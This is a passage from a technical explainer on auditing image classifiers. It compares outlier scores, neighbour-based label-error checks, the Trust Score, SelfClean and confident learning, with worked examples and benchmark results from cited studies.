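The unchanged DINOv2 separated images from other domains almost perfectly but was poor at recognising withheld classes. Further training on the single-domain data made it better at recognising withheld classes but worse at separating images from other domains. The ResNet-50 in the last row learned to predict both its classes and the part of the DINOv2 features that does not distinguish those classes. It beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on both tasks, but an auditor can't apply this method to a finished classifier without retraining it.

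A general-purpose network is better for finding images that clearly come from a different source. The audited classifier's own features are better for finding images from an unfamiliar class, but an AUROC of about 0.72 still means many missed images and false alarms. These features also show which images the classifier represents as similar, whereas a separate network may detect a difference that doesn't affect the classifier's predictions.

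### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 scores on classifiers for three kinds of medical images. For outside images that resembled the training data, the average AUROC was 0.786 for the Mahalanobis score, 0.716 for the neighbour distance and 0.532 for the top probability. On ImageNet, by contrast, scores based on probabilities or logits tended to do better than those based on features.

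The neighbour distance performed very differently across datasets, which an average doesn't show. Its AUROC was 0.977 on brain scans, 0.616 on cell images and 0.554 on frames from gallbladder operations. On the surgical frames, its AUROC was even lower, at 0.378, for images from completely different procedures, such as eye operations. An auditor therefore can't assume a score that works on one medical dataset will work on another.

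The surgical instrument classifier also shows why class probabilities may fail on outside images. When it predicted "grasper", the average probability was 79% for ordinary test images but 94% for images of robotic instruments from another dataset. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the feature vectors of these unfamiliar instruments lay mostly near the grasper class.

A version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers of the network had the best average AUROC in the benchmark, 0.961. The researchers warn that this result may be misleading. The early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, so the score can detect a change of scanner or staining method. It did much worse on images of a different cancer type taken with the same scanner at the same institution. The method also needs outside images to set the weight of each layer, and an auditor may not have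 any.

### Atypical images and overconfidence

Outlier scores can also help an auditor judge a class probability, even when the image belongs in the dataset. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an image x as

a(x) = −max_c ln P(x | c)

where P(x | c) is the probability density of the image within class c. An image is atypical if it would be unusual in every class. To estimate the densities, they modelled the feature vectors of each class with a normal distribution and used the same covariance matrix for all classes. With these assumptions, a(x) equals half the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so it ranks images in the same order as the Mahalanobis score.

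Yuksekgonul and colleagues grouped test images by atypicality and top probability. Among images with similar top probabilities, the classifier was less accurate on the more atypical ones, which means it was more overconfident on them. So if an ordinary cat and a plush toy both have a top probability of 0.90, the prediction for the toy deserves more suspicion. The researchers also prove that overconfidence rises with atypicality in a simple model, logistic regression with two classes and normally distributed inputs, and that the effect is stronger with fewer training examples.

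This finding suggests that one temperature may not suit all images. Adjusting the probabilities according to each image's atypicality gave better calibration than standard methods alone. In a test on skin lesions, the adjustment also improved performance across skin tones without using skin tone information.

These experiments used ResNets and similar image classifiers, so the pattern may not hold for the newer designs that *Beyond Overconfidence* found to be underconfident. An auditor with labelled test images can check this directly by grouping the images by outlier score and comparing the average top probability with the accuracy in each group.

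## What does it mean when similar images disagree?

An outlier score measures how far away an image's neighbours are. Neighbour disagreement measures how many of them have a different label. The auditor finds the k images with the closest feature vectors and compares their labels with the class of the audited image. That class can be either the one the classifier predicts or the one recorded in the dataset, so there are two versions of the score:

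disagreement with the predicted class = (neighbours whose label differs from the prediction) / k

disagreement with the recorded label = (neighbours whose label differs from the recorded label) / k

Disagreement with the predicted class casts doubt on the prediction. It needs no label for the audited image, so it also works on new images. Disagreement with the recorded label casts doubt on the dataset, and the prediction plays no part in it. For four of the five invented images, with k = 10, the two scores are:

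| Image | Predicted class | Recorded label | Labels of the neighbours | Disagreement with the predicted class | Disagreement with the recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, a dog that resembles a cat | cat | dog | 5 cat, 5 dog | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, a cat labelled fox | cat | fox | 10 cat | 0 | 1.0 |
| D, a plush toy | cat | cat | 6 cat, 2 dog, 2 fox | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| E, a fox in a living room | cat | fox | 10 cat | 0 | 1.0 |

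B's neighbours match its prediction and its label equally, which suggests a borderline image. D has the same value in both columns because its prediction and label are the same. Its neighbours come from all three classes, so it may not closely resemble any of them. For C and E, all the neighbours match the prediction and not the label. This suggests a label error, but only C is mislabelled.

A simple rule flags an item if most of its neighbours have a different label. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) traces this rule to a 1972 paper by Wilson. The rule would flag C and E but not B or D. Which items it flags depends on the number of neighbours, k, so the researchers ran it with k set to 5, 10, 20 and 50 to see whether the flags were stable.

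They also used a separate test that flags an app if a classifier's prediction differs from the recorded label. The classifier must not have trained on that app, because otherwise it would tend to reproduce the label. Comparing neighbours can fail in a similar way. If a network memorises an image's wrong label during training, it may place the image among others of that wrong class, so the neighbours' labels match the wrong label.

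### The Trust Score

Counting labels ignores how close each neighbour is. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use distances instead. Their Trust Score tests the predicted class in four steps:

1. Within each class, measure how far each training image is from its k-th nearest neighbour. Jiang and colleagues used k = 10.
2. Remove the share α of images with the largest distances. These lie in the sparsest parts of their class.
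3. Find the distance from the audited image to the nearest remaining image of the predicted class, and to the nearest remaining image of any other class.
4. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class.

Trust Score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

Suppose the classifier labels an image as a cat, but the image is 2.0 away from the nearest cat and 1.0 away from the nearest dog. The Trust Score is 1.0/2.0 = 0.5, which is a warning because the image is twice as close to the nearest dog as to the nearest cat. If the distances were swapped, the score would be 2.0 and would support the prediction.

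The filter in step 2 protects the score from isolated label errors. Suppose a new cat image is 0.5 from the nearest correctly labelled cat and 0.4 from a cat mislabelled "fox". Without the filter, the score is 0.8, which is a false alarm. But the mislabelled cat is probably far from the real foxes, in a sparse part of the fox class, so the filter can remove it. If the nearest remaining image of another class is 3.0 away, the score rises to 6. A large group of similar cats labelled "fox" could still pass the filter, because they are close to one another.

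Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five small tabular datasets with three kinds of classifier. It was consistently better than the classifier's own confidence at identifying right and wrong predictions. When they trained a neural network for longer on one dataset, the score's advantage shrank as the network became more accurate.

The results on images were weaker. On MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10, the Trust Score was little or no better than the classifier's confidence. The researchers called the result on CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result". They skipped the filter on these larger datasets to save time, but report that adding it did not help.

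They also prove that, under assumptions about how the classes are distributed and with enough data, a sufficiently low Trust Score means that the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier, and a sufficiently high score means that it agrees. But even the best possible classifier gets some ambiguous images wrong, so a high Trust Score doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

### SelfClean and the recorded label

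SelfClean, the method for cleaning datasets, compares similar distances but tests the recorded label. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, define its label-error score as

s = m≠² / (m=² + m≠²)

where m= is the distance to the nearest image with the same label and m≠ is the distance to the nearest image with a different label. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a low score is suspicious.

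Suppose a cat image labelled "fox" is 0.1 from the nearest image labelled "cat" and 0.4 from the nearest one labelled "fox". Its score is 0.01/(0.16 + 0.01), or about 0.06. With the correct label, the two distances would swap and the score would be about 0.94. If both distances are equal, the score is 0.5.

SelfClean usually takes its feature vectors from a network trained on the dataset by self-supervised learning. This training uses no labels, so the network can't memorise wrong ones. One self-supervised method trains the network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph.

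Features learned from labels can still work better than self-supervised features if the labels come from another dataset. Gröger and colleagues changed 5% of the labels at random in STL-10, a set of everyday photographs. The AUROC for finding the changed labels was 0.907 with self-supervised features and 0.977 with features from a network trained on the labels of ImageNet, which contains similar objects. On X-rays of different body parts, which look nothing like ImageNet's photographs, the self-supervised features were slightly better, at 0.992 against 0.985.

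### What reviewers can learn by looking

A reviewer can look at an image's neighbours and judge whether they really resemble it, whereas a margin of 0.02 doesn't show why the classifier was uncertain. For C, the reviewer would see ten cats that look like the animal in the picture, while the ten cats for E might have only the sofa and the carpet in common with the image.

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) tested such a display on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. For each heartbeat, the interface showed the 50 nearest training examples as a bar chart of their classes, a row of dots ordered by similarity, and a plot of the selected signals laid on top of one another. The order matters because, if 40 neighbours are normal and 10 are not, the prediction of "normal" is more doubtful when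 those 10 are the closest.

Eleven physicians and three medical students used the display. They agreed with 48% of the wrong predictions when they saw neighbours, compared with 73% when they saw the predicted probability and the signal with the parts that influenced the prediction highlighted. They agreed with 70% of the correct predictions when they saw neighbours and 64% with the other display. Each person saw only four wrong predictions with each display, so these figures are rough. In one case, most of the neighbours were normal, but a participant noticed that the normal ones contained a small wave that was missing from the audited heartbeat. The abnormal neighbours also lacked this wave, and the participant chose the correct class.

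Some neighbours looked almost identical but had different labels. The original annotators had seen the heartbeats before and after the one they were labelling, but the classifier and the participants could not. Disagreement among neighbours can therefore mean that the label depends on information outside the image.

The choice of neighbours also affects what people notice. For *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 60 people without special training to accept or reject a classifier's predictions of bird species. One group saw five similar birds from the predicted species, while the other saw one similar bird from each of the five most probable species.

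| Examples shown | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 22% | 91% |
| One from each of the five most probable species | 49% | 80% |

People's overall accuracy at judging predictions rose from 54.55% to 64.58%, but the classifier had misclassified half of the pictures in the test. Its actual error rate on these birds was about 11%. If people behaved the same way at that rate, they would judge 83% of predictions correctly when shown birds from one species and 76% when shown birds from five. Showing several classes is therefore more useful for a list of flagged images, where errors are common, or when missing an error is worse than rejecting a correct prediction.

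The nearest images can be misleading even when they come from the predicted class. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were not expected to know. People who saw the nearest examples from the predicted class rated wrong predictions 2.83 out of 5 for correctness, while those who saw more typical examples of that class rated them lower, at 2.49. The two groups rated correct predictions almost the same. An oddly written digit can resemble another odd digit from the wrong class, and a typical example makes the difference easier to see.

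### Wrong labels and rare classes

The neighbours' own labels can be wrong. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a single nearest neighbour has a 20% chance of being mislabelled, while the chance that most neighbours are mislabelled is about 6% with five neighbours and 1% with eleven. But if annotators labelled nearly all cats of one breed "fox", a cat of that breed has mostly mislabelled neighbours, and adding more from the same breed doesn't help. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN Depends on its Concentration* (2018) describes this effect of concentrated errors.

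Giving some neighbours less weight can help. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025), in *LEMON*, use a network that represents images and text in the same space. For ordinary class labels, one part of their score is

s = (1/k) Σⱼ [yⱼ ≠ y] · exp(−τ₁dⱼ) · exp(−τ₂mⱼ)

The bracket is 1 if neighbour j has a different label from the audited image and 0 otherwise. The distance from the audited image to the neighbour is dⱼ, and mⱼ is the distance between the neighbour's picture and the text of its own label. A neighbour counts for less if it is distant or its picture doesn't match its label. The auditor sets the strength of these two effects with τ₁ and τ₂. If both are zero, the formula gives the plain disagreement with the recorded label.

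Rare classes have the opposite problem, because correctly labelled images can get high disagreement. If a class has eight images and k is 20, each image has at most seven neighbours from its own class, so its disagreement with the recorded label is at least 13/20, or 0.65, even if every label is right. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, therefore set k to the square root of the number of images with the same recorded label. This gives about 71 neighbours for a class of 5,000 images and 3 for a class of eight. But they tested the method on datasets with classes of roughly equal size, so the results don't show how well this rule works for rare classes.

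Rare groups within a large class are harder to protect, because the auditor may not know they exist. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024), the best number of neighbours, k, rose with the share of wrong labels but had to stay smaller on a dataset of coloured digits, where each class consisted of several small clusters. An auditor who raises k to average out label errors may therefore flag more correctly labelled images from rare groups.

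Reviewers may not recognise this problem. In the electrocardiogram study, one type of abnormal heartbeat made up only 2.7% of the training data, so there were too few similar examples to fill the list of neighbours. Participants saw that the neighbours were a poor match but didn't consider that the class might be rare.

### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates, such as two photographs of the same object, can hide a label error if they share the wrong label. For example, the cat labelled "fox" has a SelfClean score of 0.06. If the dataset also contained a second photograph of the same cat, labelled "fox" and 0.01 away, m= would fall from 0.4 to 0.01 and the score would rise to 0.99, making the image look correctly labelled. The share of disagreeing neighbours is less sensitive. With k = 10, one such duplicate would lower it only from 1.0 to 0.9, although ten would lower it to zero.

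Gröger and colleagues estimate that near-duplicates make up 14.8% of Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs, and 3.9% of PatchCamelyon, a dataset of tissue images. Auditors can reduce their effect on neighbour disagreement by finding them first and leaving them out of one another's lists of neighbours. Near-duplicates with different labels are also worth checking, since one of the labels is probably wrong.

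### Neighbours that repeat the classifier's mistake

Neighbours found using the audited classifier's own feature vectors are not an independent check on its predictions. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, found the nearest training image to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The neighbour's label matched the network's prediction for 32.8% of the images when they used features from the network's first layer, and for 88.1% when they used the last layer. On handwritten digits, the last-layer match was 99.8%.

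An auditor would expect a neighbour to match a correct prediction, but it can also match a wrong one. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, found that networks often misclassify an image because its feature vector lies closer to an image of another class than to images of its true class. The nearest neighbours of such an image may match the wrong prediction. This may be one reason the Trust Score added so little on CIFAR-10, where Jiang and colleagues measured distances in the classifier's last layers.

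Image E's prediction and its ten cat neighbours come from the same feature vector, so a reviewer who counts them as two separate pieces of evidence will be too confident in the prediction. Neighbours from a separately trained network are a better check. If that network responds less to the furniture, it may place E among foxes, while C should still have cat neighbours.

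## Which score finds the most errors, and does combining them help?

Four research fields try to tell a classifier's right predictions from its wrong ones: misclassification detection, outlier detection, uncertainty estimation and selective classification, in which the classifier may abstain. Each field has its own measures and mainly compares its own scores with each other. Jaeger and colleagues tested scores from all four fields on the same task, accepting predictions that scored above a threshold and measuring how many wrong ones were accepted. No score consistently beat the highest probability the classifier assigned to any class.

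### Risk and coverage

Their measure comes from the risk-coverage curve, which shows how the error rate changes as predictions are accepted one at a time, from most to least trusted. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted so far, and risk is the error rate among them. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

Suppose five predictions, ranked from most to least trusted, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The risk is 0 after the first and second, 1/3 after the third, 1/4 after the fourth and 2/5 after the fifth. The average is 0.197. If both errors came last, the average would be 0.13, the lowest possible value for a classifier with two errors in five.

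AURC therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the ranking. Jaeger and colleagues want it to reflect both because some methods change the classifier. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class, ranked errors better than the top probability averaged over repeated dropout passes. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout method had a lower AURC, at 0.067 against 0.073 for ConfidNet. When scores are computed on the same finished classifier, accuracy is the same for all of them, so only the ranking affects AURC.

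### Where the top probability wins

Jaeger and colleagues used six datasets and several kinds of shift (ways new images differ from the training data). The table shows the AURC of two scores for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The images in the last three rows belong to none of the classifier's classes, so every prediction on them is wrong.

| Test images | Top probability | Mahalanobis distance |
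|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| New subtypes of known classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted, for example by noise or blur | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| Unknown classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| Unknown classes from TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

The Mahalanobis distance helped only with some unknown classes. Across the study, the top probability, with or without dropout, was best or close to best on everything except unknown classes.

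Rounding can make the top probability look worse at finding errors than it is. Computers usually store it as a 32-bit number, which rounds values very close to 1 to exactly 1, and images with the same value can't be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, 82% of the transformer's predictions were rounded to 1. The AUROC for finding errors was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, so a paper that reports a better score than the top probability may have compared it with rounded values. An auditor can use 64-bit numbers or rank images by the gap between the top two logits, which needs no softmax.

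### A distance that made the ranking worse

Gogulapati tested whether adding a distance to the class probabilities helps find errors. This is the distance from an image's feature vector to the average vector (centroid) of its predicted class, with each of the 512 features scaled by its standard deviation. Gogulapati used logistic regression to combine the top probability, the entropy and the distance into one estimated chance of error. The regression was fitted on 1,000 separate images, 76 of which the classifier had misclassified.

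| Score | AUROC | AURC | Accepted at the 5% risk target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 84.8% |
| Distance to the centroid | 0.822 | 0.0185 | 62.0% |
| Top probability and entropy | 0.924 | 0.0086 | 84.8% |
| All three | 0.881 | 0.0136 | 80.6% |

The last column gives the share of test images whose predictions a system could accept while keeping the error rate at or below 5% with high statistical confidence. The system set its threshold using 1,000 labelled images. With only 250, it could still accept 70.8% of predictions using the top probability, but no threshold on the distance or the three-part score met the target.

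Adding the distance worsened the ranking most among the most trusted predictions. The 5,000 most trusted predictions contained 8 errors when ranked by top probability and 34 when ranked by all three signals. Among the 9,000 most trusted, the counts were almost equal, at 283 and 286.

These results come from one network and one training run. When Gogulapati resampled the test images, adding the distance to the other two signals lowered AUROC by 0.035 to 0.049 in 95% of the resamples. The choice of test images therefore doesn't explain the drop, but a second training run could give a different result.

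### Neighbour distances that beat the margin

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, reached the opposite conclusion with a method called DuFP. It takes the predicted class from the classifier but ignores the class probabilities. Instead, it estimates how densely the training images of each class c surround an image's feature vector v:

f(v | c) = η / (V · r_c(v)ᵈ)

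Here r_c(v) is the distance from v to the k-th nearest training image labelled c, d is the number of features and V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. The number of neighbours k is a fixed share η of the images in the class. Multiplying each density by the class's share of the training data, and dividing by the sum over all classes, gives an estimated probability P(c | v). If ĉ is the predicted class and c* is the most probable other class, the two parts of the score are

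ambiguity = P(c* | v) / P(ĉ | v)

atypicality = 1 / f(v | ĉ)

DuFP takes the logarithm of each part and rescales it to run from 0 to 1 over the test set. It then adds the rescaled parts, a and t:

score = (1 − λ)a + λt

With classes of equal size, both parts depend only on an image's distances to its predicted class and to the closest other class. An image with distances of 0.5 and 0.6 is as ambiguous as one with distances of 1.0 and 1.2, because the ratio is the same. But the second image is twice as far from its predicted class, so it is more atypical and ranks as more suspect. The ambiguity part alone is close to an inverted Trust Score, except that it uses the distance to the k-th neighbour instead of the nearest one.

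Li, Chen and colleagues report a measure from software testing, the average percentage of fault detection, or APFD. For N images with M errors at ranks t₁ to t_M, starting from the most suspect image,

APFD = 1 − (t₁ + … + t_M) / (N·M) + 1/(2N)

In the earlier example of ten images with problems in 1st and 6th place, APFD is 1 − 7/20 + 1/20 = 0.70. A random order gives 0.5 on average. If e is the classifier's error rate, APFD equals (1 − e) · AUROC + e/2. In the example, e is 0.2 and AUROC is 0.75, which again gives 0.70. The two measures therefore always rank scores in the same order on a given test set. A high error rate narrows the range of APFD, because even a perfect ranking reaches only 1 − e/2.

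DuFP was compared with 23 other methods on four image datasets and two text datasets, each in a clean, a corrupted and a partly adversarial version. In the adversarial version, half of the inputs were ordinary and half contained small changes designed to fool the classifier. DuFP ranked first in 14 of the 18 settings and second in the other four. The table gives APFD in percent on the image datasets, with the margin's result listed before DuFP's.

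| Dataset | Clean | Corrupted | Partly adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 83.9 / 87.5 | 54.7 / 55.9 | 51.7 / 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 / 78.8 | 70.1 / 72.5 | 49.8 / 55.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.8 / 90.9 | 87.8 / 90.0 | 50.4 / 65.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 87.0 / 87.4 | 86.3 / 86.6 | 84.5 / 85.1 |

DuFP's lead ranges from 0.3 to more than 15 points. The largest leads are on adversarial sets where ranking by margin was barely better than random. On the adversarial SVHN set, DuFP lost to a crude method that ranks images by how many of the network's units they activate, which scored 69.4. On clean SVHN, that method scored only 67.0, far below the margin. Good results on adversarial images are therefore a poor guide to how well a score finds ordinary errors.

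### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in their distance measure, images, classifier, method of combining signals and choice of weights. Other studies give some idea of how much each difference matters.

A centroid describes a class poorly if its images form several groups instead of one compact group. Neighbour distances don't have this problem. When Li, Chen and colleagues replaced DuFP's neighbour-based density with four other estimates, including a single normal distribution per class, the ranking got worse. But the effect may be modest. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared distances on six networks that classify ImageNet. The distance to the 100th nearest image of the predicted class beat the Mahalanobis distance by 0.003 to 0.022 in AUROC. Gogulapati's distance is cruder than Mahalanobis because it ignores correlations between features, so a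 better distance might improve on it by more. However, the improvement would have to be 0.10 to match the top probability.

A better distance score can also be redundant with the class probabilities. Shin and Kim found that measuring distance within the predicted class, instead of to all training images, raised the distance score's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined distance with the top probability, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. The classifier's last layer already separates the classes, so the class probabilities contain much of what the distance measures. Shin and Kim therefore remove the directions in which the feature vectors vary most and measure distance in the remaining directions.

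DuFP's largest leads came on adversarial images. On three of the four image datasets, its lead was much larger on the adversarial set than on the clean one. On corrupted images, the lead grew only slightly for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and shrank for the other two datasets, although the high error rate on corrupted Fashion-MNIST may hide part of the lead there.

An attack can distort the class probabilities directly by pushing the logits towards a wrong class. Kalita and Singh measured this with attacks that could change each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255. The top probability separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing, because the attacked images tended to have the higher top probability. The consistency score, which checks whether a prediction survives mild alterations, had an AUROC of 0.83. An attacker who accounted for this check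 could evade it, but far fewer of those attacks changed the prediction.

The remaining leads, on clean images, such as the 3.6 points on Fashion-MNIST, may have to do with differences between the classifiers. The CIFAR-10 network in the DuFP study was right on 80.3% of test images, compared with 92.9% for Gogulapati's. Shin and Kim found that adding a distance helps more when the top probability ranks errors poorly. They compared two copies of the same transformer that differed only in their last stage of training. Adding the distance gained 0.08 percentage points on shifted images for the copy whose top probability had an AUROC of 0.878 on clean images, and 0.42 points for the copy with an AUROC of 0.865.

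The DuFP results fit this pattern only partly. The margin's AUROC on clean images, converted from APFD, was 0.839 for CIFAR-10, 0.866 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.906 for SVHN and 0.917 for ImageNet-100. DuFP's lead was smallest on ImageNet-100, consistent with the pattern, but it was larger on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

### How to add two scores

The scale of the scores matters when they are added. In the data for Gogulapati's logistic regression, the top probability had a standard deviation of 0.074, so two images with top probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99 are only 0.13 standard deviations apart. If the probabilities are right, the second prediction is 100 times as likely to be wrong, yet an ordinary difference in distance can outweigh that gap and reverse their order. Gogulapati suggests, but did not test, that this explains the extra errors among the most trusted predictions, where the top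 probabilities are closest together.

Shin and Kim avoid the problem by converting each score to a rank. For the distance, they take the share s_r of correctly classified validation images that are further away than the new image. For the top probability, they take the share s_m of those images with a lower top probability. The combined score, called CANARY, is

S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

and a low value is suspicious. On five networks and 385 combinations of network and shift, it matched or beat the top probability in 379 cases by AUROC, and the largest loss was 0.0002. The gains were small too. The average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on the transformer and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on the network where the top probability was weakest.

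The studies also choose their weights differently. Shin and Kim pick the w that gives the highest AUROC on clean validation images, and the chosen values were between 0.70 and 0.95. Setting w = 1 uses the top probability alone, so a search that includes this value can't produce a lower AUROC than the top probability on those validation images. Logistic regression doesn't guarantee this, because it chooses the weights that make the observed errors most probable, and Gogulapati had only 76 errors to fit them to.

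Li, Chen and colleagues chose DuFP's λ using labelled images held out from the training data. They used 0.2 on most datasets but 0.01 on ImageNet-100, where the leads were smallest, so the score there was almost pure ambiguity, with hardly any combining. The rescaling is another weakness because it depends on the lowest and highest values in the test set. One extreme image can squeeze the other images' values together and change how much each part counts.

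Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from a different question, which is what an ideal score would measure. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, it is the ratio

p(v | prediction right) / p(v | prediction wrong)

If a reviewer is willing to set aside a given share of the right predictions, a threshold on this ratio lets the fewest wrong ones through. An ordinary outlier score doesn't measure the ratio's denominator, so it can flag an image in a sparse region even if the classifier is usually right there.

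Heng and Soh therefore measured an image's Mahalanobis distance to the training images the classifier got right and to those it got wrong, and used the difference as the score. They tested this on ImageNet with EVA, a large network. Their version of AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one.

| Score | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.322 |
| Top probability | 0.256 |
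| Difference of two Mahalanobis distances | 0.183 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.161 |
| Logit gap plus the difference | 0.155 |

The contrast with wrong predictions improved the distance score far more than adding the resulting difference improved the logit gap. Adding it helped more with CLIP, a network that matches images to class names without training on labelled examples of those classes. For CLIP, combining the logit gap with a neighbour-based version of the difference lowered the normalised AURC from 0.246 to 0.187. The method needs misclassified training images, but a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, as Gogulapati's did, misclassifies very few.

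### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could separate these explanations by training the two CIFAR-10 networks, one 80.3% and one 92.9% accurate, with several random seeds each. For every trained network, they would compute the centroid distance and the neighbour distance, then combine each with the logit gap, once by logistic regression and once by a weighted sum of log ranks. They would choose all weights on the same clean validation images and report AUROC separately for clean, corrupted and adversarial test images.

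If the neighbour distance helped with both ways of adding the scores and the centroid distance helped with neither, the centroid would be the cause of Gogulapati's negative result. If log ranks made even the centroid distance harmless, the cause would be the logistic regression. A benefit that appeared only on the less accurate network would suggest that the classifier was the cause. Part of this can be tested without training a network, because Gogulapati saved the scores of every test image and anyone with that archive can add them in a different way.

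For now, an auditor of a well-trained classifier should start with the top probability or the logit gap. A distance is worth adding if it improves the ranking on labelled images that weren't used to choose its weight.

### Two thresholds instead of a sum

In a weighted sum, a very high top probability can cancel out a high outlier score. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses separate limits instead, accepting a prediction only if the outlier score is low enough and the top probability is high enough. For the five invented images, limits of 2 for the outlier score and 0.6 for the top probability would reject D, the plush toy, for its high outlier score and B, the dog that resembles a cat, for its low top probability. The other three would pass, including E, the misclassified fox.

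Their test sets mix ordinary images with images from outside the classifier's classes, and accepting an outside image always counts as an error. They adapt two measures to a pair of thresholds. One is F1, which combines precision P, the share of accepted predictions that are right, with recall R, the share of all ordinary images that the rule accepts with a right prediction:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They report the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves, and they calculate AURC from the lowest risk that any pair achieves at each level of coverage. A pair whose outlier threshold accepts everything is the same as a single threshold on the top probability, so neither result can be worse than with the top probability alone, and only the size of the improvement is informative.

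On ImageNet, the table compares the top probability, the Mahalanobis distance and the two combined. "Near" images come from classes similar to ImageNet's, while "far" images, such as pictures of textures, look clearly different.

| Score | AURC, near | AURC, far |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.252 | 0.099 |
| Both, with two thresholds | 0.226 | 0.077 |

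The second threshold lowered AURC by 6% with near images and 21% with far ones. But the highest F1 hardly changed (from 0.7055 to 0.7056 with near images and from 0.7905 to 0.7926 with far ones), so an auditor who needs only one balanced setting would have gained almost nothing.

These figures also depend on choosing the best thresholds after seeing the test results. In a more realistic trial, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds using CIFAR-100 images mixed with outside images from CIFAR-10, and applied them to new CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. F1 was 0.244 with the top probability alone, 0.249 with an outlier score alone and 0.260 with both. The best pair of thresholds for the digits would have reached 0.319, so tuning on CIFAR-10 images instead of digits lowered F1 by more than adding the second threshold raised it.

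## How many flagged images are really mislabelled or out of place?

Auditors often look for wrong labels with confident learning, which compares recorded labels with class probabilities. This is the standard method that missed most of the wrong labels on the scanned pages in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. The share of its flags that are correct depends heavily on the dataset, ranging from 15% to more than 90% in the tests described below.

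### Confident learning step by step

The method has five steps:

1. Split the dataset into parts, for example four, and predict the images in each part with a classifier trained on the other parts. These class probabilities are out-of-sample, because no classifier has trained on the images it scores.
2. For each class, average its probability over the images recorded as that class. This average is the threshold for the class.
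3. Give each image a likely label, which is the most probable class among those that reach their threshold. If no class does, the image has no likely label.
4. Count the images in a table of recorded against likely labels, and estimate from it how many labels are wrong.
5. For each image, subtract the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the recorded label. Rank the images by this margin, lowest first, and flag as many as the estimated number of errors.

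The first step matters because a network can memorise wrong labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10N, which gives the CIFAR-10 images new human labels. In the version they used, 39.4% of the labels were wrong. After two passes through the data, the network's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels. After 40 passes, they differed from only 0.6%, so comparing predictions with labels would have found almost none of the wrong labels.

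Suppose that the thresholds in the invented example are 0.85 for cat, 0.80 for dog and 0.75 for fox, and that the class probabilities are out-of-sample.

| Image | Recorded label | Classes that reach their threshold | Likely label | Margin of the recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an ordinary cat | cat | cat (0.98) | cat | 0.97 |
| B, a dog that resembles a cat | dog | none | none | −0.02 |
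| C, a cat labelled fox | fox | cat (0.96) | cat | −0.95 |
| D, a plush toy | cat | cat (0.90) | cat | 0.84 |
| E, a fox in a living room | fox | cat (0.96) | cat | −0.95 |

The method flags C and E as images labelled fox that are probably cats, although E's label is right. It does not count B as a conflict, because B's probability of 0.48 is far below the threshold for cat. A simpler rule that flags every image whose prediction differs from its label would also flag B. Each class has its own threshold because a classifier may be less sure of some classes than of others.

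Now suppose these images belong to a dataset of 1,000 with the following counts.

| Recorded label | Likely cat | Likely dog | Likely fox | No likely label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 380 | 16 | 4 | 100 | 500 |
| dog | 12 | 224 | 4 | 60 | 300 |
| fox | 16 | 4 | 140 | 40 | 200 |

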